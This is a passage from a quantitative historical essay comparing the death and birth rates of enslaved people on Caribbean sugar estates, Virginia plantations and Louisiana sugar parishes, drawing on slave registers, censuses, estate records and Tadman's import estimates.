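The letters are less useful for judging Sutch's claim. A trader buying an eighteen-year-old didn't need to know whether her owner had rewarded her mother for having children, pressed her to marry young, or threatened to sell women who had none. An owner could do all of this on an ordinary tobacco farm. The letters make breeding farms unlikely, but they can't show how much pressure ordinary owners put on women to have children.

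### What owners intended, knew and accepted

Three claims about worker deaths on Caribbean slave plantations need different evidence: that owners meant workers to die, that they did not know how to prevent the deaths, and that they accepted the deaths as a consequence of making sugar. Writers on Caribbean slavery sometimes treat these claims as one.

The Antigua planter's story comes closest to showing that planters meant to work people to death. He described a scheme to wear people out before old age, when they would still need food but could do little work. William Wilberforce, who led the campaign against the slave trade in Parliament, likewise accused most owners of working slaves out in a few years and replacing them with Africans, but he was arguing for abolition. Owners did keep people who could no longer do field work, and Tharp's valuers listed five medical attendants as worth nothing.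 The documents show that some managers were indifferent to deaths or even pleased by them, but contain little evidence that planters in general meant to kill their workers.

Planters who testified in the inquiries of 1788 to 1792 mostly said that the losses were beyond their control. This suited them politically, because if births could never replace the dead, the colonies needed the slave trade. Tobin, by then a sugar merchant in Bristol, gave nine reasons why estates could not maintain their numbers. They included the shortage of women, venereal disease, abortion, long breastfeeding, drink and mothers' neglect of their children, but not hard work or lack of food.

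The procedure also encouraged one-sided evidence. The House of Commons' *Minutes, &c. Reported to the House*, printed in 1790, come from a committee that heard witnesses chosen by opponents of abolition and questioned by their lawyers. One lawyer represented planters, merchants and creditors of the sugar colonies who lived in Liverpool. Ramsay and Coor supported abolition, so we should be cautious about their most shocking stories too. The testimony is most reliable where the two sides agreed. Ramsay said that women returned to the field three or four weeks after giving birth, and Tobin said a month. Both said that the women took their babies with them, although Tobin added that an elderly woman watched the infants under a shelter.

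Testimony about abortion is especially hard to use. Planters and doctors often said that enslaved women ended pregnancies to protect their sex lives. In *This horably wicked action*, Clover (2007) examines the documented case of Catalina, a woman who took a herbal drink on a Jamaican estate in 1824. He notes that writers of the primary sources rarely described specific acts and usually spoke of abortion in general terms. Some women refused to raise children for their owners. Sabrina Park, on trial in Jamaica for killing her three-month-old child, told the court that she would not raise a child "to work for white people". But a few cases can't show how far such refusals lowered the birth rate.

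Ignorance explains some deaths, especially from lockjaw (tetanus), which killed many newborns. Doctors blamed cold air, smoke, damp houses and the mothers' habits. Adam Anderson, a doctor in Jamaica, came closer when he blamed infected matter where the umbilical cord separated. Nobody yet knew that the bacteria lived in soil and especially in the manure that field workers carried. Castles said he lost more than a third of the babies on his own estates within a month of birth. He had medical training and a financial reason to save them, so if he was telling the truth, he didn't know how.

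He may have exaggerated. In Grenada's slave registers for 1820 and 1830, only about 5 percent of babies died within a month. Owners may not have registered some who died in the first nine days, so the true figure probably lies between his estimate and the registers. Better survival would lower the cost of raising a worker and move the price at which births become worthwhile towards the lower half of the table.

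Owners who tried to increase births after 1807 were often puzzled by the results. Matthew Lewis, a novelist who had inherited two Jamaican estates, gave each new mother a dollar and built a hospital for women in childbirth. In 1818, his list of expected births included only eight of more than 150 women. John Webb, an agent for the absentee owner Joseph Foster Barham, told his employer that he was "at a loss" to explain the falling numbers on the Mesopotamia estate. Webb insisted that the women were not overworked, though he had reason to present himself as blameless. Richard Dunn, who later studied the estate's records, blamed exhausting labour, poor food and sexual exploitation by white staff.

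Planters knew that hard work reduced births. Edward Long, a Jamaican planter and historian, compared estates' sugar output with the growth of their slave populations. He concluded that on estates producing at least one hogshead (a large barrel) of sugar a year per slave, few children would survive, because their mothers had no time to look after them. He also observed that domestic slaves had more children than those on livestock farms, who had more than those on sugar estates. Morgan's *Edward Long's observations on Jamaican slavery and British slave trade abolition* describes him as an ardent supporter of the slave trade who accepted only in old age, in 1804, that it could end. His admission is therefore more convincing than the same statement would be from an abolitionist such as Ramsay.

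The private letters support the same conclusion. When Parliament abolished the slave trade, Samuel Jeffries, one of Penrhyn's agents, wrote that planters must now "be satisfied with less produce and make the Negroes more easy". He recommended giving the heaviest work to the men so that the women would probably raise more children. Jeffries was writing to his employer, so he had no parliamentary committee to persuade. He assumed that planters could have eased the work earlier but would have produced less sugar. The claim that owners accepted the deaths as a cost is the best supported of the three. The letter doesn't show how many lives lighter work would have saved.

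## Deaths and births in registers, censuses and plantation books

A workforce shrinks if its members die young or have few children. The replacement-cost argument is mainly about deaths and explains low births only indirectly, through the choice to buy adults instead of raising children. So it matters how much of the contrast between the Caribbean and the United States came from deaths and how much from births. Planters' letters don't give death or birth rates, so historians have had to get them from government registers, censuses and the books of individual estates.

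### Registers, censuses and estate books

After Parliament banned the slave trade, abolitionists campaigned for a register of everyone enslaved in the British colonies, to prevent smuggling and to see whether owners were treating people better. *Slave Registers and British Guiana* dates the first returns to Trinidad in 1813, and by 1817 every British colony in the Caribbean was making them. Britain didn't register births and deaths at home until 1837. In Jamaica, owners first listed every slave by name, sex, age and origin (African or Creole), then reported births, deaths, purchases, sales and escapes every third year (Ward 2022, *Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817-32*). The registers used in Koplan's *Slave Mortality in Nineteenth-Century Grenada* also give causes of death, signed by a physician.

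Owners supplied the information themselves and often rounded ages to the nearest ten. The most serious gap is in the records of babies, because an owner who reported only every third year could easily leave out a child who had lived for a week. Barry Higman, the historian who has worked most with the registers, estimated that as many as a quarter of Jamaican births went unrecorded, mainly because the babies died of tetanus within days.

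The United States had no general registration of births and deaths under slavery, so demographers work from the census, which counted slaves every ten years. Few captives arrived from abroad after 1808, so almost everyone over ten in the 1860 census had already been in the country in 1850. Subtracting their number from the 1850 total gives an estimate of deaths. But a baby who was born in 1852 and died in 1853 appears in neither census.

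A few owners kept lists good enough for a historian to follow named people from year to year. In the Caribbean, these lists are the best evidence from before 1807, when planters could still buy captives from slave ships. Most come from large estates whose papers happened to survive, and the bookkeepers failed to record many babies.

### Births and deaths around 1830

The Caribbean rates in this table are Higman's, taken from the registers and reprinted by Sheridan. The American birth and death rates are Engerman's estimates. Births and deaths are per thousand people per year.

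| Enslaved population | Years | Births | Deaths | Births minus deaths | Infant deaths per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaica | 1817–1820 | 23.6 | 24.3 | −0.7 | up to 250 in the first days alone |
| Jamaica | 1829–1832 | 23.2 | 28.0 | −4.8 | up to 250 in the first days alone |
| Barbados | 1817–1820 | 31.7 | 28.3 | +3.4 | no reliable figure |
| Barbados | 1829–1832 | 40.7 | 30.6 | +10.1 | no reliable figure |
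| Trinidad | 1816–1819 | 19.3 | 37.6 | −18.3 | no reliable figure |
| Trinidad | 1825–1828 | 18.0 | 25.5 | −7.5 | no reliable figure |
| Demerara | 1817–1820 | 20.9 | 30.3 | −9.4 | no reliable figure |
| Demerara | 1829–1832 | 20.2 | 34.7 | −14.5 | no reliable figure |
| United States | about 1830 | about 50 | 20–30 | +20 to +30 | about 300 (1850–1860) |

If these figures are right, births account for the whole difference in population growth between Jamaica and the United States. Engerman estimates that Jamaica had 23 births and 26 deaths per thousand a year around 1830. If the American population had 50 births per thousand a year and grew by 25 percent a decade, it had about 28 deaths per thousand, slightly more than Jamaica.

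If a quarter of Jamaican births went unrecorded and all those babies died, the true birth rate was about 31 per thousand and the true death rate about 34. Natural decrease is still 3 per thousand, because each unrecorded baby is missing from both counts. But deaths now account for about 6 of the 25 points between Jamaica and the United States in natural increase, and births for the other 19.

Death rates also depend on the age of the population. On York, a Jamaican sugar estate, 68 percent of the slaves were between fifteen and forty-four in 1778, but only 49 percent were in 1829. After 1807 planters could no longer buy young adults from Africa, and the people they had already bought grew old. Ward finds that Jamaica's excess of deaths over births between 1817 and 1832 came mainly from the ageing of these last African captives. Some of the deaths in the table are therefore ordinary deaths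 of old people, not evidence of how hard owners worked them.

The registers are more informative about differences within an island. Sheridan sorted Grenada's deaths in 1817 by the number of slaves each owner held.

| Slaves in the holding | Number of slaves | Deaths per thousand |
|---|---|---|
| 11–50 | 2,594 | 18.9 |
| 51–100 | 3,180 | 28.9 |
| 101–200 | 10,491 | 38.7 |
| 201–300 | 5,664 | 39.0 |
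| 301–407 | 1,795 | 29.5 |

Death rates were highest on holdings of about the best size for making sugar, and Higman found the same in rural Jamaica. A contemporary historian wrote that the slave population was increasing rapidly on the smaller islands near Grenada, where people grew cotton, and attributed this to light work and plentiful fish. Slaveholders across Grenada bought and sold slaves in the same market, so replacement cost can't by itself explain why people on sugar estates died at twice the rate of people on small holdings. Replacement cost could have mattered in combination with the crop. In the earlier formula, the break-even price rises with the extra output from hard driving, and a sugar mill that ran day and night could use far more extra labour than a small farm. But the difference in death rates could also come from the low, wet ground where sugar estates stood, or from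 crowding and bad sanitation in their slave quarters.

### American babies

Births exceeded deaths in the United States even though a great many babies died. Steckel found that 46 percent of enslaved children died before fifteen, against 28 percent of Southern white children, not counting stillbirths. *A Dreadful Childhood* (1986), his survey of the evidence, shows how estimates of infant mortality rose as historians tried new methods. A 1951 estimate from plantation records was that 153 of every thousand babies died in their first year. Later estimates from the census ranged from 183 to 302, and Steckel's own was about 350. He thought that nearly half were lost before the end of the first year if stillbirths were included. For both of his figures to be right, about one birth in five must have been a stillbirth.

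McDevitt-Irwin disputes most of these numbers in *US Infant Mortality under Slavery and after Emancipation*. The estimate of 183 came from a misread table and should have been about 250. Other researchers used census methods designed for adult deaths. Steckel inferred birth weights from children's heights and then deaths from birth weights, but populations with short children don't always have high infant mortality.

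McDevitt-Irwin uses the sex ratio of young children instead. Baby boys die more often than baby girls, so a population that loses many babies ends up with fewer boys. Data from Europe and several settler countries, where officials did record infant deaths, give this relationship:

Percentage by which girls outnumber boys under five = −4.95 + 0.224 × infant deaths per hundred births

With no infant deaths, the formula gives about 5 percent more boys than girls, close to the normal ratio at birth. In the 1850 census, Black girls under five outnumbered Black boys by 1.92 percent, so the formula gives (1.92 + 4.95)/0.224, or about 31 infant deaths per hundred births. White boys outnumbered white girls by about 3.5 percent, which implies about 7 deaths per hundred.

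The estimate depends on the assumed sex ratio at birth. In the United States today, Black mothers have about 3.5 percent more boys than girls, compared with 5 percent for white mothers. If that difference existed in 1850, the estimate for Black babies falls from about 310 deaths per thousand to about 240. McDevitt-Irwin thinks the modern difference reflects mothers' poorer health, since women under severe stress miscarry boys more often. He treats the sex ratio as a measure of the health of mothers and babies together. Even the lower estimate is at least three times the white rate. After emancipation, the same method gives about 200 deaths per thousand for Black babies, with almost no change for white babies, so slavery probably caused many of the earlier deaths.

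American owners had to raise their future workers, but somewhere between a quarter and a third of those children died in infancy. This is more consistent with the upkeep rule than it may seem, because high replacement costs for adults don't necessarily protect infants. Infants were worth so much less than grown women that an owner who moved a pregnant woman to lighter work gave up immediate labour for a small and uncertain return.

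### Deaths before 1807

The registers begin ten years after the last legal slave ship arrived, so they don't include the deaths of newcomers during seasoning. According to Sheridan, historians generally believe that about a third of captives died within three years of landing, and the higher estimates mentioned earlier reach half. In 1788 the Jamaican assembly attributed the island's losses mainly to the deaths of newly imported Africans and of infants.

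James Chisholme, a doctor who gave evidence to the assembly, said many captives landed with dysentery or ulcers they had developed on the voyage. Ships' surgeons dried up the sores before the sale so that buyers saw clean skin, and the disease came back later. Chisholme was speaking for planters who wanted to blame the ships, but other doctors' reports also suggest that tropical fevers were not the main problem. Several said that malaria was rare or mild among black patients and that yellow fever almost never killed them. Most West Africans had probably gained some immunity to yellow fever in childhood.

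We can use these figures to make a rough estimate of Jamaica's death rate in the eighteenth century. Between 1751 and 1775 the natural decrease was about 30 per thousand a year, between Sheridan's 27 and Burnard's 34. Nobody recorded the birth rate. If it was 31, as in the corrected figures for 1830, the death rate was about 61; if it was only 23, the death rate was about 53. Higher mortality would then explain between half and nearly two-thirds of the difference in natural increase between Jamaica in this period and the United States in 1830. For Jamaica around 1830, it explained about a quarter.

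Seasoning caused part of this. To replace a yearly loss of 30 per thousand, planters had to buy 30 newcomers, of whom about ten would die during seasoning. That leaves between 15 and 23 extra deaths per thousand among babies and people who had already survived seasoning. The estimate is crude, particularly because it applies American rates from 1830 to the 1760s. But estates of this period had an unusually large share of people in the prime of life, who should have had the lowest death rates.

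In the replacement-cost argument, the deaths of newcomers count differently from the deaths of seasoned workers. A planter who never overworked anyone would still have lost many newcomers to diseases caught on the ship, and those deaths resulted from his decision to buy. Only the deaths of seasoned workers could have resulted from the pace of work a planter set.

### Mesopotamia and Mount Airy

Richard Dunn spent some forty years comparing the Jamaican sugar estate Mesopotamia with Mount Airy, a plantation in tidewater Virginia. He pairs them in *A Tale of Two Plantations* because both owning families kept lists over many years that let him reconstruct individual lives.

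| | Mesopotamia, Jamaica | Mount Airy, Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1762–1833 | 1808–1865 |
| People listed | 1,103 | 973 |
| Births | 420 | more than 586 |
| Deaths | 751 | more than 293 |
| Births minus deaths | −331 | +293 |
| Bought | 415 | not given |
| Sold | 4 | 99 |
| Moved to distant work sites | very few | 329 |

The Virginia birth and death totals are inferences from a ratio. *From Minnesota to Barbados*, an earlier account by Dunn in Commonplace, describes nearly two recorded births for every death at Mount Airy, though it gives 979 people instead of 973. With a surplus of 293 births over deaths, that ratio implies somewhat more than 293 deaths and 586 births.

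Mesopotamia had 268 people in 1762. By 1833, the estate had added 420 people by birth and 415 by purchase. Over the same years 751 people died, seven escaped for good, and the owners freed twelve and sold four habitual runaways off the island. That left 329 people, so the figures balance exactly. If the population averaged about 320, the estate had 18 births and 33 deaths a year per thousand people. Both true rates were higher, because the bookkeepers left out many babies who died within hours or days.

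Only 137 of the 415 people the owners bought came directly from slave ships. The other 278 came from other Jamaican estates and had usually survived seasoning already, so a buyer could expect fewer of them to die. But these sales only moved people within Jamaica, and the island as a whole could make up its losses only from the ships. After 1820 the owners stopped buying, and the number of slaves fell from 421 to 329 in thirteen years.

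Mount Airy's owners had more enslaved people than they wanted. *A Tale of Two Plantations*, the project's website, counts 329 people whom they moved to distant work sites and 99 whom they sold. The total of 428 was 135 more than natural increase had supplied, so the plantation's own population probably shrank. Dunn traced 262 of those sent to Alabama to work on new cotton plantations. He describes families in Jamaica as stunted by death and families in Virginia as broken up by movement and sale. An owner who profits from a growing enslaved population has a reason to keep people alive, but also to sell a woman's children when they are old enough to work.

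The same contrast appears in the two colonies as a whole. By Dunn's count in *A Tale of Two Plantations*, Virginia imported about 101,000 Africans before it closed its slave trade in 1778, and had 380,000 slaves in 1807. Jamaica kept more than 800,000 of the Africans it imported, and had 355,000 slaves in 1807.

But even complete death records from both plantations wouldn't isolate the effect of replacement cost, because the plantations differed in other ways too. Mesopotamia's owners lived in England and relied on hired agents, while Mount Airy's lived among their slaves. The crops and diseases were different. The records also cover different periods. Planters could buy from slave ships for almost two-thirds of the years that Dunn studied at Mesopotamia, but American imports had ended before or just as the Mount Airy records began.

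Michael Craton reconstructed life on Worthy Park, another Jamaican sugar estate, from its books. The estate's records of causes of death run from 1792 to 1838, covering years before and after the import ban. Higman used evidence from certain Jamaican estates and parishes to show that slave populations did not always start to grow once most of their members were Creoles, correcting Curtin's assumption that they would.

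### Did newcomers live only seven years?

Popular histories often claim, rarely citing a record, that an African captive lived about seven years after reaching the Caribbean. The closest statement from a planter is that slaves on certain estates in Antigua seldom lasted more than nine years, and he presented those estates as extreme.

Mesopotamia's early lists allow a partial test. An inventory of August 1727 names 90 slaves, and later inventories show how many of them were still there. The last column is calculated by assuming that these 90 people had the same risk of death every year and lived another seven years on average.

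| Year | Still on the estate | Expected if they lived seven more years on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1736 | 67 | 26 |
| 1744 | 42 | 8 |
| 1762 | 22 | fewer than one |

The next inventory gives a similar result. In 1736 the estate had 248 people, and most of the adults had been bought in the previous nine years. Seventy-four of the 248 were still alive and on the estate in 1762. If the seven-year figure were right, about six would have been. A few lived to be very old. Love, for example, was about fifteen in 1727, worked in the field gang for some forty years, lived another thirty without working, and died at about eighty-three.

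The 1736 list includes children and omits anyone who died during seasoning before the inventory, so it doesn't represent new arrivals. To estimate how long newcomers lived, we have to add the seasoning deaths back. Suppose 40 percent of newcomers died within three years, and the rest then died at about 4.5 percent a year, roughly the loss among the people on the list. Half of newcomers would die within seven years of arriving, but average survival would be about fifteen years.

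So the claim could be true if it means that half of all newcomers died within seven years. Even that depends on a high estimate of seasoning deaths. If only a third died in the first three years, it would take about nine years for half to die. As an average, seven years is much too low for Mesopotamia. It may have been right on some other estates, but no record discussed here supports it for the Caribbean as a whole.

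The average was the more important number for a planter, who had to spread the purchase price over the years of work he expected. A captive expected to work fifteen years cost less than half as much per year as one expected to work seven, although the planter had to wait longer for the return. Early deaths made each purchase a gamble in which many buyers lost nearly all they had paid and some got forty years of labour.

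### Sugar estates where births exceeded deaths

The slave population of Grand Sable, a sugar estate on St Vincent, grew because births exceeded deaths. Smith (2018), in *‘Not that of mere accident, but of humane treatment’*, describes how defenders of slavery used the estate to argue that good owners could improve conditions gradually, without Parliament freeing anyone. The Reverend Thomas Browne, who owned the estate in 1832, gave a committee on the island an account of its success. Smith finds the defenders' explanations inadequate.

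Grand Sable was unusual in other ways. It was the largest of the 123 estates on St Vincent, with 515 apprentices in 1837, according to Searchlight (2013). An earlier Thomas Browne, a loyalist exile from the American Revolution, had obtained the land after planting cotton in the Bahamas. The Bahamas and Barbados were the only British Caribbean colonies whose registers show more births than deaths throughout 1816–1834. If Browne's workers came with him, the estate's first workers had survived seasoning long before and probably included many women and children. The estate would then have had a higher birth rate than its neighbours even if the work was just as hard.

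Smith also analysed sugar output on 108 St Vincent estates between 1817 and 1827. An estate with 10 percent more slaves produced only about 1.5 to 2.5 percent more sugar than a similar one. An owner with plenty of workers could therefore have excused some from field work without losing much sugar. That may have helped at Grand Sable, but the same was true of other estates on the island, and most of those were losing people.

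Another exception is Blairmont, a group of plantations in Berbice (now part of Guyana) with 1,298 slaves in 1819. *Slave Registers and British Guiana* counts 120 births and 108 deaths there over the next three years. Almost all the adults were African, so births could exceed deaths without a Creole majority. The article suggests that giving children fairly light jobs until they were sixteen or seventeen helped. When slavery ended in 1834, the owner claimed compensation for about 1,600 people, and the article attributes most of that growth to births. But a surplus of 12 every three years would have added only about 60 people by then, so unless births rose sharply, many of the other 240 must have come from elsewhere.

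Even estates on the same island could have very different results. An appendix to *The West Indies in 1837* gives totals for three sugar estates in Dominica between 1817 and 1834:

| Estate | Slaves in 1817 | Births | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointe Mulâtre | 175 | 89 | 53 |
| Good-will | 200 | 63 | 142 |
| Canefield | 163 | 41 | 145 |

Pointe Mulâtre's reported death rate was about 16 per thousand a year, well below any rate in the first table. It probably had a young population, or a manager who failed to report some deaths. The British colonies had hundreds of sugar estates, so we should expect the populations of a few to grow because of favourable ages or luck, and defenders of slavery would have chosen to publicise those estates.

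Barbados is better evidence because it was an entire sugar colony with about 80,000 slaves. By the early 1830s its birth rate was 40.7 per thousand, nearly as high as that of the United States, and its death rate was not much higher than the American one. Planters there had long relied less on new captives, and women outnumbered men. Sheridan adds that estates grew much of their own food under supervision, which may have helped feed people in the hungry months before harvest. Sugar therefore did not make natural decrease inevitable, but all these examples come from after 1807, when no British planter could legally buy a replacement from Africa.

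### The dispute over mortality and fertility

Fogel and Engerman used Higman's figures for Jamaica to argue that the contrast with the United States came mainly from births rather than deaths. Their evidence that long breastfeeding kept births low comes from lists of mothers and their children, which show larger age gaps between siblings in the Caribbean than in the United States.

Critics point out that the Jamaican data start in 1817. By then nobody was dying during seasoning, and men no longer greatly outnumbered women, so the comparison leaves out the conditions under which most Caribbean slaves had lived. The lists also include only surviving children, which makes births look further apart than they were. If a woman gives birth every two and a half years and every second baby dies, her surviving children will be five years apart. The same is true in the United States, where many babies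 also died, so the objection weakens the evidence on breastfeeding but doesn't refute it.

Childlessness is harder to explain by breastfeeding, which spaces children further apart but doesn't prevent the first one. Morgan reports that about half the enslaved women in the British Caribbean had no children in the mid-eighteenth century, and as many as a third at emancipation, compared with 10 percent in the United States. If a third of women are childless instead of a tenth, and the others have as many children as American mothers, a birth rate of 50 falls to about 37. That would account for roughly two-thirds of the difference between the corrected Jamaican birth rate and the American one. Some of the women recorded as childless had probably lost babies whom nobody registered. Even so, poor health, exhaustion and the lack of a partner probably mattered more than the age of weaning. Women on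 Louisiana sugar estates also had few children, although almost all were American by birth.

Fogel and Engerman also credited the high American birth rate partly to good food. Men in shipping records of the domestic slave trade to New Orleans averaged about 67 inches, tall for the period, but traders picked strong, saleable people for that market. Two plantations that measured men for shirts in the 1850s recorded an average of 64.6 inches among 55 field hands. The sample is small, but it is better evidence of how plantation workers were fed, because nobody had selected these men for sale.

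If Fogel and Engerman were right about mortality throughout the slavery period, the pace of work that Caribbean owners chose would have killed few extra people, and replacement cost would not explain the deaths. It might still explain the low births, if planters who could buy adults refused to give women time for children. But if African customs caused the low births, the price of captives would have little to do with the contrast between the Caribbean and the United States.

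But the argument predicts similar death rates in Jamaica and the United States between 1817 and 1834, because owners in both places could no longer import replacements and so had reason to spare the workers they had. Evidence against the argument would have to show that seasoned workers died no faster than American slaves in the years when planters could still buy from the slave ships.

Mesopotamia's 1736 list suggests that they did die faster. At the overall American death rate of 28 per thousand, about 120 of the 248 people on it would have been alive in 1762, instead of 74. Most people on the list were past infancy and should have died at a lower rate than the American one, which includes the many deaths of infants. But some of the 248 were recent arrivals who had not finished seasoning, and a few may have left the estate alive, so the true difference was probably smaller. The list also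 can't show whether the extra deaths came from the pace of work, the food or the unhealthy ground beside the river, where the owner's wife, her sister and one of his sisters had died.

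## Louisiana sugar: the same crop inside the United States

Southern Louisiana allows a narrower comparison than Mesopotamia and Mount Airy do. Planters there grew sugar under American law and bought enslaved workers in the same market as cotton planters. Nearly all of their workers came from other American states. In a 2000 study of the district, the historian Michael Tadman asked whether sugar planting alone could make deaths exceed births.

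Louisiana planters first grew sugar commercially in the 1790s. Never more than about 6 percent of American slaves worked in sugar, nearly all of them in a group of southern parishes (Louisiana's name for counties). The enslaved population of these parishes rose from about 20,000 in 1820 to about 90,000 in 1860.

Frost made the harvest even more hurried than in the Caribbean. Planters had to cut and mill most of the crop between October and January, before a hard freeze could ruin the standing cane. Witnesses told the US Treasury in 1846 that the boiling season lasted about seventy days of eighteen hours each. The rest of the year, workers dug drainage ditches, planted cane, spread manure and chopped wood for the sugar house.

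### How Tadman measured the losses

Between 1840 and 1860 the slave population of the sugar parishes grew at each census because planters kept buying people from states such as Virginia, Maryland and the Carolinas. Tadman studied the thirteen parishes that produced most of the sugar. For each decade, he added the number of people brought in to the number there at its start, and compared the total with the next census. If births had equalled deaths, the two figures would have matched.

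| Thirteen sugar parishes | 1840s | 1850s |
|---|---|---|
| Slaves at the start of the decade | 51,792 | 73,829 |
| People brought in | 26,783 | 26,970 |
| Total if births had equalled deaths | 78,575 | 100,799 |
| Slaves at the end of the decade | 73,829 | 87,340 |
| Natural decrease | 6% | 13% |
| Normal natural increase of US slaves | 27.8% | 23.4% |

Tadman thinks the loss in the 1840s was probably at least 13 percent too, because his estimate of how many people traders marched to the district overland was cautious. In 1844 Edmund Forstall, a New Orleans merchant, put the natural decrease at about 1 percent a year, which is close to Tadman's figures. The Agricultural Society of Baton Rouge claimed 2.5 percent in 1829, but it wanted a higher tariff on foreign sugar, so it had reason to exaggerate planters' costs.

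### Extra deaths and missing children

At normal American rates of growth, the thirteen parishes would have had 121,230 slaves in 1860, including the newcomers and their children, but they had 33,890 fewer. Tadman divided this gap into excess deaths and births that never happened.

For the deaths, he used the share of American slaves who normally survived from one census to the next. By that standard, 82,440 of the people in the parishes should have been alive and aged ten or over in 1860, but the census found 67,520. The difference of 14,920 is 44 percent of the gap. Spread evenly over the decade, these extra deaths imply an annual death risk of about 4.4 percent, compared with 2.1 percent for similar people elsewhere. (Anyone who escaped or whose owner moved them out of the district also counts as a death in this method.)

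The other 56 percent of the gap was a shortage of children. About 40 percent of that shortage came from a lack of women. In 1860 there were 28,205 men and 19,946 women aged fifteen to forty-nine. The rest came from women having fewer surviving children. For every thousand women in this age group, the sugar parishes had 922 children under ten, compared with 1,320 in the South as a whole.

Planters created the shortage of women by their purchases. Two-thirds of the people they brought in were male, whereas buyers in the rest of the South bought men and women in roughly equal numbers. Slave traders across the South knew that buyers in New Orleans wanted strong young men, and a Richmond auctioneer wrote in an 1850 circular that "good shipping men are in demand". In the 1860 census, men were 59 percent of working-age slaves in the sugar district. *Plantation Slavery in Antebellum Louisiana*, on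 the reference site 64 Parishes, states that over two-thirds of the enslaved people in the district were men, but that was the proportion among those planters bought.

In Tadman's figures for the 1850s, the extra deaths at ages ten and over contribute more to the natural decrease than the shortage of women does. If we remove the effect of the shortage, deaths still exceed births by enough to shrink the population by about 6 percent. If we instead remove the extra deaths, births slightly exceed deaths. Tadman nevertheless gives the planters' preference for men a central place in his explanation.

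Later research supports Tadman's view that hard work reduced births. But Follett's *Heat, sex, and sugar* finds that conceptions on large Louisiana sugar estates peaked during the harvest, when hours were longest, and fell sharply at other times of year. Follett attributes the fall to heat, exhaustion, overwork and poor nutrition. Shortening hours only during the harvest might therefore have done little to raise the birth rate.

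### How reliable are the import figures?

Tadman's conclusion depends on his estimate of how many enslaved people entered the sugar parishes, because nobody counted them. Federal law required ships carrying slaves along the coast to file lists of them. Surviving lists name 18,647 people who arrived in New Orleans in the 1840s. Tadman compared the lists with the novelist Harriet Beecher Stowe's record of shipments from Baltimore and found that they contained 67 percent of her total. He therefore raised his estimate of arrivals to 27,831.

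He then used the sex ratio to work out how many of these people went to sugar planters. Men made up 58.4 percent of the people on the lists, 67.6 percent of those whom sugar planters bought and about 50 percent of those whom other planters bought. If *s* is the share who went to sugar planters:

0.584 = 0.676*s* + 0.5(1 − *s*)

This gives *s* = 0.48. He assigned 80 percent of that group to the thirteen parishes, then added people who came by ship from Mobile, overland, or down the Mississippi.

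The estimates for the 1840s are sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. If men made up 52 percent of the people other planters bought, rather than 50 percent, the estimated number of newcomers falls from about 27,000 to about 23,000, and the natural decrease falls from 6 percent to under 2 percent. With fewer than 22,000 newcomers, births would have exceeded deaths.

The 1850s estimate rests on weaker evidence but has more room for error. The ship lists for this decade cover only 1850 to 1852. For the later years Tadman relied on a slave trader, Philip Thomas, who wrote in December 1859 that about 3,000 people were for sale in New Orleans. From this Tadman inferred that traders sold some 7,500 people from other states during the 1859–60 season. Pacific Standard's *The Financial Meltdown of the New Orleans Slave Market* reports a much lower average of 3,600 sales a year between 1856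 and 1860.

The table shows the result of using the lower figure and keeping Tadman's other assumptions. The first row gives the smallest number of newcomers that could account for the people aged ten and over in the 1860 census, if sugar slaves survived as well as other American slaves. The second row applies the share of people sold in New Orleans who came from other states, which was only about 30 percent in notaries' records from 1840 to 1852.

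| People brought in during the 1850s | Natural increase or decrease | Extra annual death risk at ages ten and over |
|---|---|---|
| 9,100 (smallest number consistent with normal survival) | +5% | none |
| 12,700 (3,600 sales a year, 30 percent from other states) | +1% | 0.5 points |
| 18,300 (3,600 sales a year, all from other states) | −5% | 1.2 points |
| 26,970 (Tadman's estimate) | −13% | 2.3 points |

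Tadman's figure is probably closer to the truth than the second row, because notaries missed many sales. They recorded 17,000 people from other states for 1840–1852, while the ship lists, though incomplete, include 23,000. But the size of the loss is uncertain, and the estimate of extra adult deaths is especially sensitive to the number of newcomers. It is much safer to say that natural increase among sugar slaves was far below the American norm of 23.4 percent, since it is at least 18 percentage points lower in every row of the table.

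### The same malaria with a different crop

Southern Louisiana was unhealthy, so disease alone might explain these losses. Yellow fever was notorious in New Orleans but rarely struck the plantations, and cholera had disappeared from the sugar estates by the early 1850s. Malaria was more serious, so Tadman compared the sugar parishes with cotton parishes in western Louisiana that lay in the same belt of high malaria.

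In 1860 these cotton parishes had 1,226 children under ten for every thousand women aged fifteen to forty-nine, while the sugar parishes had 922. The average for all the states that brought in slaves was 1,104, so the cotton parishes were above average despite the malaria. Women in both districts lived under the same state law, and neither group was unusual in following African customs of long breastfeeding. Cotton planters also bought people from other states, some of whom had to leave children behind.

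This is strong evidence that malaria didn't cause the shortage of children. It is weaker evidence about adult deaths, which the ratio doesn't measure. Malaria might still have killed more adults in the sugar parishes if people exhausted by the harvest were less able to survive it, as Tadman believes. In that case, disease and overwork would both have contributed to the same deaths. The rice district of South Carolina had even worse malaria, but births there still slightly exceeded deaths.

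### What a field hand cost and what sugar brought in

Louisiana planters paid full American prices for their workers. Sutch's *Slave prices, value of the slave stock, and annual estimates* lists three series of New Orleans prices for male field hands in their prime. Their decade averages rise by about 60 percent.

| Series, named after its compiler | Average, 1840s (dollars) | Average, 1850s (dollars) | 1860 (dollars) |
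|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips | 832 | 1,354 | 1,800 |
| Engerman | 712 | 1,143 | 1,513 |
| Kotlikoff | 670 | 1,046 | 1,451 |

By Tadman's figures, losses rose in the 1850s, or stayed about the same if he is right that he undercounted newcomers in the 1840s. They should have fallen if a higher price were enough to protect workers.

At the Engerman average price, 2.3 percentage points of extra death risk cost a planter about 26 dollars per worker per year. The true cost was probably lower, because the women and older workers among the dead would have been cheaper to replace. Children lost through low fertility or early death add about 5 dollars per working adult each year if each would have been worth 200 dollars by 1860, which is only a guess. Hard driving therefore had to bring in about 31 dollars more per worker each year to break even.

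Two Louisiana planters who answered a Treasury questionnaire in 1830 described estates that produced up to about four hogsheads of sugar per field hand, each holding roughly 1,000 pounds. A writer in the 1850s valued a crop of about 240,000 hogsheads at 12 million dollars, or 50 dollars a hogshead. *Tariff and Profit in the Antebellum Louisiana Sugar Industry* (Whitten 1970) puts operating expenses at about 10 to 13 dollars a hogshead. On these figures, a planter cleared about 38 dollars a hogshead, or about 150 dollars per hand at four hogsheads each, before paying for his land, machinery and slaves. That falls within the typical yearly hire rate of 100 to 200 dollars in the South.

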